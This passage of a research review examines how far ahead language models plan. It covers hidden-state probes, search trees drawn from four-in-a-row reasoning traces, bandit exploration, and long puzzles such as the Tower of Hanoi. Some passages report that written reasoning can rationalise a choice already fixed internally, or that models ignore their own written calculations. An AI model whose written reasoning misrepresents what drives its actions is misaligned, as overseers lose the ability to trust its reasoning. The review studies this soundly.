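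The correct answer ranked first for 89–92% of questions that needed one fact, 39–43% of those that needed two, and 53–63% of short deduction and tracking problems. A plausible wrong answer ranked first at most 5% of the time on these tasks. On object-ordering puzzles, the correct answer ranked first only 5–7% of the time, less often than a wrong one. An early answer can therefore result from a few steps of internal work, but the results on ordering puzzles are consistent with Tele-Lens's account.

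In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general-knowledge questions, their probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, well before another language model could do so from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, probe accuracy started near chance and rose as the reasoning progressed.

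Their probes combined hidden states from all the tokens so far. Linear probes on a single token's state did little better than chance, even on the easy questions. Tele-Lens also reads one token at a time. Its nonlinear step makes it more powerful than a linear probe, but it may still miss answers that the model stores in other tokens' states. Probes that combine states could instead overestimate what the model has worked out, because a flexible probe can combine information that the model itself hasn't yet combined.

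High probe accuracy late in the reasoning also needs careful interpretation. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), probe accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. Just before a model writes a word, its hidden state has to contain that word. Tele-Lens's jump at the end of the parity task may therefore partly reflect the model preparing to write "odd" or "even".

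As in the rhyme studies, the model may not use the information that a probe can read. Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit the early answers to see whether the final ones changed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on whether to call an external tool, a choice that agents often face. A linear probe could predict the choice before the model wrote its reasoning, in some cases before the first token. Shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. This is good evidence that an agent can lean towards an action before it reasons in writing. But the choice concerns only a single action, and the request itself may make the need for a tool obvious.

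### Do hidden plans contain alternatives?

A hidden plan could contain a single route or several competing ones. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with two correct routes and one decoy. The three routes shared no intermediate points. They compressed the models' hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes from before the answer contained about each route.

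When the model gave one correct route, its earlier states contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. On longer paths the ratio fell to 1.45, and the share of problems solved fell from 92% to 60%. The models seem to retain information about an unused alternative, but less clearly as the path gets longer. The researchers didn't test whether this information affects which route the model gives.

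The horizon also depended on the task. In models trained on an artificial grammar, information about upcoming choices dropped to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. On the short paths, the states before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first, as expected if the model works backwards from the goal. None of these models wrote reasoning, so any planning had to happen internally.

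### Does writing replace hidden planning?

A model may have a short hidden horizon during writing either because it leaves to the text some work it could do internally, or because the task never fitted into one forward pass. Tele-Lens's clearest results don't settle which, because Qwen3-32B can't do parity, Cycle or Subsum without writing, so it had no hidden solution for the writing to replace.

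*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) suggests that models often can't discover long plans within one pass. In its experiments, models trained on planning problems of a fixed depth were rewarded only if they got every hidden step right. GPT-4o learned to plan only two steps deeper than a transformer with 1.6 million parameters. Other models have learned many more steps when their training also included easier problems, so the limit seems to come from what training finds rather than from the architecture.

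However, one parity measurement is hard to explain by depth. With one digit left, the model has just written the count so far, and the last digit is in the prompt. Combining them takes very little calculation, yet the probe still scored 0.51, close to chance. In the two strings that Xu and colleagues print as examples, about half the digits are the target, so the count so far gives no hint by itself. Unless the probe missed the result, the model apparently doesn't do even this step until it writes it out. Researchers could check by interrupting the count with one, two or five digits left and making the model answer immediately. If it can answer correctly with five digits left while the probe stays at chance, the writing is replacing work that the model could have done internally.

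A more general test would give one model the same questions with and without written reasoning, and train the same kind of probe in both conditions. The model should be able to answer the questions directly. If the probe can recover the answer early only when the model can't write out its reasoning, writing replaces hidden planning. If the probe recovers it equally well in both conditions, the model still plans internally when it can write. On questions that the model can't answer directly, a probe that fails in both conditions would suggest that the model can't do the task in one forward pass.

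The instruction to reason or to answer directly would have to come before the question, because an instruction at the end can't change how the model processes the question. A hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens. Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House and then added "Think step by step". "Canberra" was already readable from the hidden state at the question mark, and it would have been just as readable if the prompt had then asked for a one-word answer.

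No study appears to have made this comparison. Xu and colleagues came closest by comparing early probe readings with direct answers. The early readings were less accurate, as one would expect if a model postpones work when it can write out its reasoning. But they compared a probe with the model's own output, not the same probe in two conditions, so a weak probe could also explain the gap.

Some findings suggest that written reasoning doesn't completely replace hidden planning. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models that write out their steps often try to solve the problem directly from the question at the same time, and the two attempts converge in later layers. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generated random samples, and their hidden states predicted later tokens better as the models wrote more.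 The text may have helped the models settle on a plan, or it may have become more predictable.

Writing could also replace hidden planning during training, since a model that can always write out its reasoning gains little from learning to plan silently. To test this, one could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with written reasoning and one without, and compare how many steps each can handle when neither is allowed to write. The Tele-Lens study did not include such a comparison for its 7B model.

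## Search written out in reasoning traces, and whether moves depend on it

When a model compares possible futures in writing, researchers can read them without a probe. In a board game, they can list every move the model considers, measure how far ahead each line of play goes, and delete parts of the text to see whether the model's move changes. Chen and colleagues did all three in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether written lookahead affects what a model does.

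### From text to trees

Chen and colleagues used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably much rarer in training data than chess, so models can't rely much on memory, and psychologists had already studied how people play it. Each pair of the 27 language models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Full reasoning was available for only 14 of the models, which left 9,696 reasoning traces to analyse.

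GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. Every first move considered in a trace became a branch, with the opponent's possible replies below it, then the model's counter-moves, and so on. Depth counts moves by either player, so the model's first move is at depth 1 and the opponent's reply is at depth 2. A person also converted 140 of the traces into trees by hand. The human's trees and GPT-5's had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%, and most of the mismatches were small.

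The trees were shallow: their maximum depth averaged 1.78 moves across models and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Models that wrote larger trees won more often. The researchers also ran GPT-OSS-120B at two effort settings, and it wrote larger trees and won more at the higher one. Since the model was the same, this is good evidence that more reasoning improved its play. It doesn't show that deeper lookahead was the reason, because extra reasoning can also help a model notice that it has misread the board.

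To separate breadth from depth, Chen and colleagues predicted each model's win rate from the number of first moves it considered and its maximum search depth. The coefficient was 0.075 for breadth (p = 0.0025) and −0.015 for depth (p = 0.82). The breadth result is fairly solid, but the depth result is weak because there were only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.06 for depth, so its true effect could be as large as that of breadth.

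### Four formulas for choosing a move

The researchers then compared four formulas for predicting a model's move. All four use a score *h*(*s*) for a board *s*. The score adds points when the player has two or three pieces in an unblocked line or has pieces near the centre, and subtracts points when the opponent does.

The *full-tree* formula scores the last board on each written line and uses value backup to pass the scores up the tree:

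- *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) if the text goes no further than *s*
- *V*(*s*) = the largest *V*(*s*′) if the model moves next
- *V*(*s*) = the smallest *V*(*s*′) if the opponent moves next

Here *s*′ stands for each board that the text reaches from *s* in one move. The *myopic* formula uses *h* for the board right after each first move and ignores everything deeper. The *discount* formula mixes the two:

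*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ × (the largest or smallest *V*(*s*′)).

This formula equals the myopic formula at γ = 0 and the full-tree formula at γ = 1. Here γ measures how much the boards deeper in the written tree affect the choice, whereas the discount factor in reinforcement learning describes how much a player values later rewards. Finally, the *no-tree* formula applies *h* to every legal first move, whether or not the model wrote about it.

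Suppose a model considers two first moves. Move A leads to a board that scores 3, and the opponent's two possible replies lead to boards that score −4 and 2. Move B leads to a board that scores 2, and the replies lead to boards that score 1 and 2. The opponent will choose the reply worst for the model, so the full-tree formula gives A a value of −4 and B a value of 1. All four formulas then give each move a probability proportional to e^*V*, where *V* is the move's value.

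| Formula | Value of A | Value of B | Predicted chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Discount, γ = 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 12% |
| Full-tree (γ = 1) | −4 | 1 | 0.7% |

The prediction switches from A to B when γ passes one sixth. If a model keeps playing moves like A, the myopic formula will fit its choices much better than the full-tree formula. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights in *h* separately for each formula and language model, then compared how well the formulas predicted the moves.

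The myopic formula predicted choices better than the full-tree formula for all 13 language models with enough data. Where the two formulas disagreed, only the myopic one was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree one was right on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. Both formulas also predicted choices better than the no-tree formula, so the first moves listed in the text help predict the choice.

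The researchers tested whether their method could tell the formulas apart by generating artificial moves from each one. For 12 of the 13 models, it identified the right formula whichever one had generated the moves. They also replaced the patterns in *h* with a more general set. The myopic formula still fitted every model better than the full-tree one, but γ was no longer negligible for some of them. It was 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and for GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.44 at medium effort and 0.21 at high effort. Any of these values would switch the choice to B in the example. Chen and colleagues write that the models' choices are best explained by a formula that ignores deep moves "entirely", which is too strong for these two models. GPT-OSS-120B won more at high effort than at medium, even though its choices gave less weight to the deeper boards. This comparison rests on a single pair of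 estimates.

### What the myopic formula can still foresee

A formula that ignores written replies can still account for some of them. The opponent plays next after the model's first move, so an unblocked row of three opposing pieces means the model is about to lose. If *h* subtracts enough points for such a row, the formula won't select that board, even though it doesn't simulate the reply. Chen and colleagues found that the language models whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. So "myopic" here describes how the models use their written trees, and their choices may still take the next turn into account.

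The full-tree formula is also at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to how models use their lookahead. The 140 traces transcribed by hand contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so most first moves had no written reply. Suppose a model considers move A, which scores 3, and writes down a reply that leaves a score of 1. It also considers move B, which scores 2, but writes no reply to it. The full-tree formula compares 1 with 2 and predicts B. But a board tends to look worse after the opponent has moved, and the best reply to B might leave a score of 0. A model that worked this out without writing it down would correctly play A, and the comparison would count its choice as evidence for the myopic formula. Chen and colleagues let the weights depend on whose turn it is, which may reduce this problem but can't remove it.

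### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A good fit doesn't show what causes a choice, so Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the first move it belonged to and the depth of every move simulated in it. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave each model the rest as its own finished reasoning, and had it name a move immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final choice, so that the model couldn't copy it. Deleting only those paragraphs changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns.

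The next table shows how often the move changed for each of the three models. As a control, the researchers did the same to the largest branch the model had not chosen.

| Paragraphs about one first move | Chosen move | Largest unchosen branch |
|---|---|---|
| All deleted | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Those simulating only the first move restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
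| Deeper paragraphs restored as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The models' choices depend on what they have written, since deleting the chosen branch often changed the move, while deleting another large branch almost never did. Nearly all of the effect came from paragraphs that do not simulate a reply.

In the last row, the only paragraphs restored were those that simulated first moves alone or replies alone. Paragraphs that followed a first move through to its reply, or further, were still left out. This makes the second row more striking, because the models returned to their original move on over 95% of turns without seeing any of those lines. But it also means that the small difference between the last two rows is weak evidence about deep lookahead, especially as there was hardly any effect left to reverse.

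The main problem is that the first-move paragraphs may contain conclusions the model reached by looking further ahead. Claude's labels included one for paragraphs that end a branch with a verdict, such as that a move looks strong. If a verdict named only the first move, the researchers would have restored it with the other shallow paragraphs, even if the model had reached it by following the line several moves deep. Deleting the deeper lines after the verdict has been written therefore can't show whether the model needed them to reach it.

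The models may also have looked ahead without writing it down. They still chose the same move on 68.0%, 61.2% and 39.8% of turns after the researchers deleted the whole branch. Some of these moves were probably obvious, such as blocking a row of three, and the researchers kept the opening paragraphs, where the models often pointed out threats. But the chess network Leela can look several moves ahead in one forward pass, so a language model might also look ahead a little when it names its move. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

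The experiment shows that a model about to answer relies mainly on short statements about its first move. To find out where those statements come from, researchers could stop the reasoning just before one, change the deeper line so that the opponent wins, and let the model write the statement itself. If the model still called the move strong, that would be much better evidence that it ignores its own lookahead.

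### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues compare the average depth of 1.78 with 4 to 6 moves for people playing the same game. The human figure comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Because nobody can observe a person's planning directly, psychologists mostly infer it by finding a search program that makes similar choices (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*).

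Van Opheusden and colleagues used a program that builds a tree of likely continuations, drops weak branches and sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board. Fitted to 40 players, it correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves held back for testing. Its planning depth is the length of the best line in its tree. The researchers note that their estimate of 4 to 6 moves is higher than what players reported and what earlier studies found. The program plans its later moves only loosely, and it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When the researchers made it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell.

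One figure therefore measures the length of the best line in an inferred tree, while the other measures the length of the longest line in a written one. A language model may look further than it writes, and a person asked to write out their thinking might record only a move or two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measures differ. It would be fairer to fit the same search program to the language models' moves, or to build trees from what people say when asked to think aloud.

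Their claim that human performance depends mainly on deep search also goes further than the evidence. Thirty people who practised over five sessions gained about 90 rating points, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

People who are new to a game don't seem to search deeply either. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 302 people play games they had never seen, such as tic-tac-toe on larger boards or with different rules for winning. They compared a program that scores the board after each possible move, much like Chen and colleagues' myopic formula, with one that searches about five moves deep. On average across 9,892 moves, the shallow program gave the players' actual moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deep program did. It predicted moves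 best of all the programs tested in 37 of 41 games, although deeper versions did about as well near the end of a game.

Chen and colleagues' models received the rules in their prompt and had no practice at the game, so first-time players are arguably the better comparison. By that standard, a shallow formula fitting the models' choices isn't surprising. But unlike first-time players, the models sometimes write out longer lines of play that seem to have little influence on their moves.

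### Why a model might not use its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations, and more than one could be true. A transformer may have trouble passing values back through a tree when the branches are scattered over a long text. A model may have learned to look for immediate threats instead of comparing final positions. Ignoring the deeper lines may also be the right choice, since predictions of later boards are less reliable, and a short horizon can be best for a planner with an inaccurate model of the world. Finally, training may not remove useless lookahead because it carries little penalty for a language model, whereas people have more reason to stop thinking when it no longer helps.

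There is some evidence that the lines of play models write out can be unreliable. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on a game with noughts and crosses on a three-by-three board. In one example, the model recommends a move because the opponent will then have to play in the centre, which is already occupied. The paper emphasises that the move is still optimal. But under ordinary tic-tac-toe rules, the model has already lost, because only two squares are empty and the opponent wins by taking whichever one the model leaves. Both moves are then equally "optimal", so the example shows that the model's plan was wrong, but not that the model can choose a good move without a sound plan.

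A model that makes mistakes like this is better off ignoring its plan. If unreliable lines cause the shallow choices, a model that tracks the board accurately should benefit from looking further ahead.

### Models trained to search

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on text records of chess and three other games, with evaluations from strong game programs. Given a chess position, it names a legal move and works out the resulting board correctly more than 99% of the time, even in random positions unlike those in normal play.

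They first added an external search program, which queries the model for moves, values and resulting boards and keeps the tree itself. The model's estimated chess rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points. The model's predictions are therefore good enough for lookahead to help, but the external program passes the values back up the tree.

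For internal search, the model learned to write the search tree itself in a single response, including the value of each position, and then choose a move. The tested trees followed up to four moves at each point and went up to two moves beyond the first. Playing strength increased with the length of the written search. In one position, the model initially rated a move to d6 highest, but after following its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

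The training explains much of the difference from four-in-a-row. Schultz and colleagues' model learned from millions of examples in which the final move followed from values passed back through the written tree. General reasoning models may have seen few such examples. The training also required a game program to evaluate positions, and most agent tasks have no such program. Because the researchers didn't delete branches, the higher ratings don't show how much each part of the written tree contributed. One could fit Chen and colleagues' formulas to this model's moves to see whether γ is well above zero.

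A model can also fail to use a good line of moves because it loses its place in the tree. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested this in *LinTree* with a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) trained to write out searches for three kinds of puzzle. In Blocks World the model rearranges stacks of blocks, in Navigation it finds a way around obstacles on a grid, and in Sokoban it pushes two boxes onto their targets. One version of the model recorded each action and the resulting state. The other also numbered each state and noted which earlier state the action started from, so it was always clear where the search had gone back to. Both versions were trained on examples of search and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct solutions and a small penalty for longer searches.

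| Method | Blocks World solved | Navigation solved | Sokoban solved | Steps searched in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written search, states not numbered | 97.3% | 94.9% | 85.9% | 63.5 |
| Written search, states numbered | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 52.8 |
| The same, with illegal moves blocked | not tested | not tested | 98.9% | 54.7 |
| External search program | 99.8% | 100% | 99.1% | 64.1 |

The external program used the same language model to score each option, but it received the correct next state from the game. With numbered states, the written search needed fewer steps than this program in all three puzzles, though it solved fewer Sokoban levels until the researchers blocked illegal moves.

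Kang and colleagues also counted failures in which the written search reached the goal but the model then gave a wrong plan. These made up 71% of the Sokoban failures without numbered states and 45% with them. They fell from about 10% to 5% of all levels, while searches that never found a solution rose slightly, from about 4% to 6%. The higher success rate in Sokoban therefore came from the model making better use of solutions it had already written down. This supports Chen and colleagues' first explanation, at least for a very small model. Their four-in-a-row models are much larger but also had to keep track of branches in ordinary prose.

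These puzzles give a model a stronger reason to use its deepest lines of search than four-in-a-row does. The solution is the full sequence of moves that reaches the goal, so the model has to copy it from a deep line in its search tree. In four-in-a-row, the model only has to name one move, and a quick judgement of the board often gives a reasonable one.

### When breadth is enough

In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied search in general reasoning models by turning their written reasoning into trees. The tasks were mathematics problems and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 3, 11, 11 and 12 give (3 − 11/11) × 12. They measured the distance in the tree between a model's successive attempts, which they call a jump. A long jump means the model went back nearly to the start and tried something quite different.

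On the Game of 24, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the ordinary models they were built from because they made more attempts, and more varied ones. The share of individual attempts that succeeded was similar for both. The researchers also generated three answers to each problem and kept the one whose reasoning had the longest average jumps. This method reached 82% accuracy for QwQ-32B and 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, compared with 76% and 77% for a majority vote among the three answers.

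More exploration isn't always better. When Zeng and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, the jumps became longer on the Game of 24 but shorter on the mathematics problems, where there are usually only one or two good approaches. Accuracy improved in both cases.

The Game of 24 results fit Chen and colleagues' finding that broader search goes with more wins, but they can't show that depth is unimportant. Combining four numbers always takes exactly three operations, so a model that has a complete solution gains nothing by looking further ahead and can only try more combinations. But when an agent is deciding whether to delete a file it may need ten steps later, listing more alternatives won't help unless it follows at least one of them far enough to see the consequence.

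## Experiments that vary the amount of written reasoning

If writing changes how far ahead an agent looks, the same model should act differently when it writes more. To test this, researchers run a model with no written reasoning, a little or a lot, or they compare a reasoning model with an ordinary model built on the same base. However, a change in the amount of reasoning often comes with a change in training or in how much text the model has to keep track of, and a better score doesn't always mean a longer planning horizon. For instance, GPT-OSS-120B won more games of four-in-a-row at high reasoning effort than at medium, although the board positions it wrote out from further ahead in the game seemed to affect its choices less.

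### Trying an untested option

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a multi-armed bandit problem, in which several options pay out at different average rates. Here the options are coloured buttons. The model has 50 presses, sees the reward after each one and tries to get the highest total.

No press changes what the buttons will pay later, but the problem still rewards foresight. Suppose one button always pays 0.5. An untried button has a 20% chance of being one that always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays nothing. Pressing it once costs the agent 0.3 on average. In return, there is a 20% chance of earning an extra 0.5 on every later press, which is worth 0.1 per press. With *n* presses left, the untried button changes the expected total by

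0.1(*n* − 1) − 0.3.

The result is −0.3 on the last press, zero with four presses left, and +4.6 with all 50 left. An agent that considers only the next reward will never try the untried button, however many presses remain.

Schmied and colleagues ran three of Google's Gemma 2 models on 64 such problems with ten buttons each. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25% of the buttons. When the prompt asked for a short piece of reasoning before each press, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Even with this reasoning, the models tried hardly any new buttons after about ten presses, and when there were 20 buttons, the largest models tried only 45% of them.

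Coverage is an imperfect measure of foresight, since an agent that pressed buttons at random would on average try more than 99% of ten buttons in 50 presses. Written reasoning could therefore have caused some of the increase by making the model's choices more varied, even if the model did not judge new information to be worth a loss of immediate reward. A model can also fail to explore for reasons that have little to do with impatience. When one button dominated the history in the prompt, the smallest model chose it 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time and tended to favour the button with the highest rewards.

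The researchers then tested whether the largest model could work out the right choice. They had it write out a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), calculate the scores in its text, and act on them. UCB scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for buttons with few presses. The model's scores identified the right button in 87% of cases. According to the detailed results, even when the calculation was correct, the model made the greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58% of the time and pressed the right button 21% of the time. The paper's introduction puts the share of greedy choices at 64%.

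This is a clearer case of a model ignoring its own reasoning than the one in four-in-a-row, where researchers had to use a formula to infer how much weight the model gave to its deeper lines. Here, the model wrote a number for every button and then chose a button that didn't have the highest number. But Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and had no training in long reasoning, so a current reasoning model may well act on such a calculation more reliably.

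Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on the rewards they earned, which reinforced whatever reasoning had come before successful choices. Both models then fell less far short of the reward from the best possible play. The share of buttons the smallest model tried first fell, then rose by about 12 percentage points, to roughly half. An extra reward for pressing an untried button during training raised it to 70%. Without written reasoning, the same training barely brought the model up to the level it had reached with reasoning before training. Allowing up to 512 tokens of reasoning per press instead of 256 made the trained 2-billion-parameter model about as good as the trained 9-billion-parameter one.

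When the researchers had the agent press every button once at the start, the largest model nearly matched UCB, which suggests that it could use information well but didn't seek it out on its own. When they trained the smallest model to imitate UCB's choices, it did about as well as UCB with or without written reasoning. A model can thus learn a far-sighted habit from examples and apply it without writing anything, much as the chess network Leela learned from the results of searches.

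### Smaller rewards sooner or larger ones later

A simpler test of patience comes from economics. In an intertemporal choice, a person or a model picks between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives the value of an option as

*V* = λ(*t*) × *r*,

where *r* is the reward and λ(*t*) is the weight for a delay of *t*. If a model's weight for a delay of one month is 0.8, then $55 in a month is worth $44 to it now. It will wait rather than take $40 today, but it won't wait if the alternative is $50.

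The prompt states both the rewards and the delays, so the model doesn't have to work out anything about the future. Its choice therefore measures how much it values later rewards, like the discount factor in the example of actions A and B, rather than lookahead. If written reasoning made a model choose the later option more often, this would be evidence that its preferences, or what it treats as a sensible answer, had changed, not that its planning horizon had become longer.

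*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models later rewards of about $25, $55 or $85 and varied both the delay and how much smaller the earlier reward was. A consistent decision-maker should choose the later reward more often when waiting pays more, and less often when the wait is longer. Most of the models, including several variants with thinking turned on, did not follow this pattern. These models' choices don't fit a stable discount rate, so one can't really say that reasoning raises or lowers it.

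Another difficulty is that a model may give the answer it predicts a typical person would give. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between at most 20 cents immediately and 20 cents in four weeks. When asked, it explained that it had no use for money and had based its answer on a model of common human decisions. A model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of what caused it. But if this explanation is right, more reasoning could make the model look less patient, because it would imitate impatient people more accurately.

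Researchers have combined such choices with written reasoning since at least 2023, when *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* had GPT-4 list its reasons before choosing and reversed the order of the options half the time. There is still little evidence on whether the reasoning itself makes a model more patient. A proper comparison would give one model the same choices with and without written reasoning, and tell it whether to decide for itself or predict someone else's decision. Researchers could then estimate λ(*t*) separately for each condition.

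An agent that decides to wait also has to keep waiting. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) is inspired by the marshmallow experiments, in which children could eat a treat now or hold out for a better one. It analyses waiting with the statistical methods that medical researchers use for the time until an event. This is closer to an agent's situation than a single decision is, since an agent that decides to run a full set of tests can give up at any later step.

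### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

Written reasoning has its largest measured effect on execution length. With the same accuracy *p* at every step and no corrections, a model completes *H* steps with probability *p*^*H*. Sinha and colleagues set this equal to a target success rate *s* and take logarithms, which gives

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

The length depends on the target as well as on the accuracy.

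| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how much a model can do in one turn by changing their running-sum task to list many words at once. They searched for the longest list whose numbers a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and a six-word limit to about one in 27.

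The gain seems to come from building on earlier text, not just from using more computation. When the researchers generated several answers in parallel and took a majority vote, models did only slightly better. But the limit of six isn't a fixed property of transformers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel. Models have also become better at working without written reasoning. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 can do without it on questions that take people about three minutes, answering with 50% reliability.

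Written reasoning also seemed to stop models from repeating their own errors. Sinha and colleagues gave a model a history of earlier turns, made a chosen share of its answers in that history wrong, and tested it on turn 100. They counted the new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong. Ordinary models became less accurate as the share of errors rose, even very large ones that were almost perfect when the history contained no errors. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on stayed equally accurate, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

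Written reasoning alone may not explain the Qwen3 thinking models' advantage. When the researchers asked ordinary models to reason step by step, errors in the history still made them less accurate. The thinking models differ in two other ways. Their reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers over plausible continuations, and the software removes their earlier reasoning before each new turn. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to their previous answers. Removing old turns from the history helped ordinary models too, so part of the benefit may come from having fewer mistakes in the history.

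All these tests supplied the plan, so a model that reaches 2,176 steps has shown only that it can keep track of its progress over many steps. This ability should help with planning, because simulating a sequence of moves in writing also requires updating a state repeatedly without error. But a model with this ability may still not simulate future steps at all, or may simulate many and then choose its move based on the first.

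### Puzzles that get longer

In the most widely discussed comparison, models had to find the steps themselves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.

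The effect of thinking depended on the size of the puzzle. On small puzzles, models without thinking did as well as models with it, or slightly better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, models with thinking did clearly better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, though models with thinking solved larger puzzles before this happened. Models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of failure they unexpectedly began to write less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left.

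The researchers used simulators to check every candidate solution in Claude's reasoning. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions before finding the right one. On large puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stayed with an early mistake. The results on medium puzzles are what one would expect if reasoning lets a model search. The results on large puzzles are closer to the premature commitment that Wang and colleagues described in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*.

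*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) disputes that the failures on large puzzles were failures of reasoning. One of the four puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with the boat that the researchers specified, so models got zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. On the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped early because the full list of moves would be very long. In a test with only a few trials, Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution, and several models solved the 15-disc version, which takes 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens.

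The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the sizes it covers, but the one about length is weaker. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs, but most models failed with fewer than nine. He suggests that the models stop before they need to, which fits the drop in written reasoning. The program doesn't show much about planning either, because a model could recall the solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a standard programming exercise.

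Sinha and colleagues argue that the models knew the plan but made mistakes in carrying it out. The models followed the right procedure for many moves before they went wrong. Shojaee and colleagues' own results support this account. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help, though it should have if the models had lacked a plan. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete the puzzle 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. Because each extra disc doubles the number of moves, a small and constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse.

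But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve discs, but only after more than 100 moves with ten. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, typically breaking a rule after about four moves. This version can be solved in just 11 moves, so neither of Lawsen's objections applies. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of it in training. River Crossing also offers more options per move than the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule determines every move, so it is probably the better test of planning. A long stretch of correct moves in one puzzle is therefore weak evidence of how far a model can plan in another.

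### Does longer reasoning cause the failures?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue more strongly that failure on long puzzles is "caused by extended reasoning, not mitigated by it". In their main task, a model must rearrange a row of up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3-mini. Accuracy fell as the shortest solution got longer, dropping below 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model.

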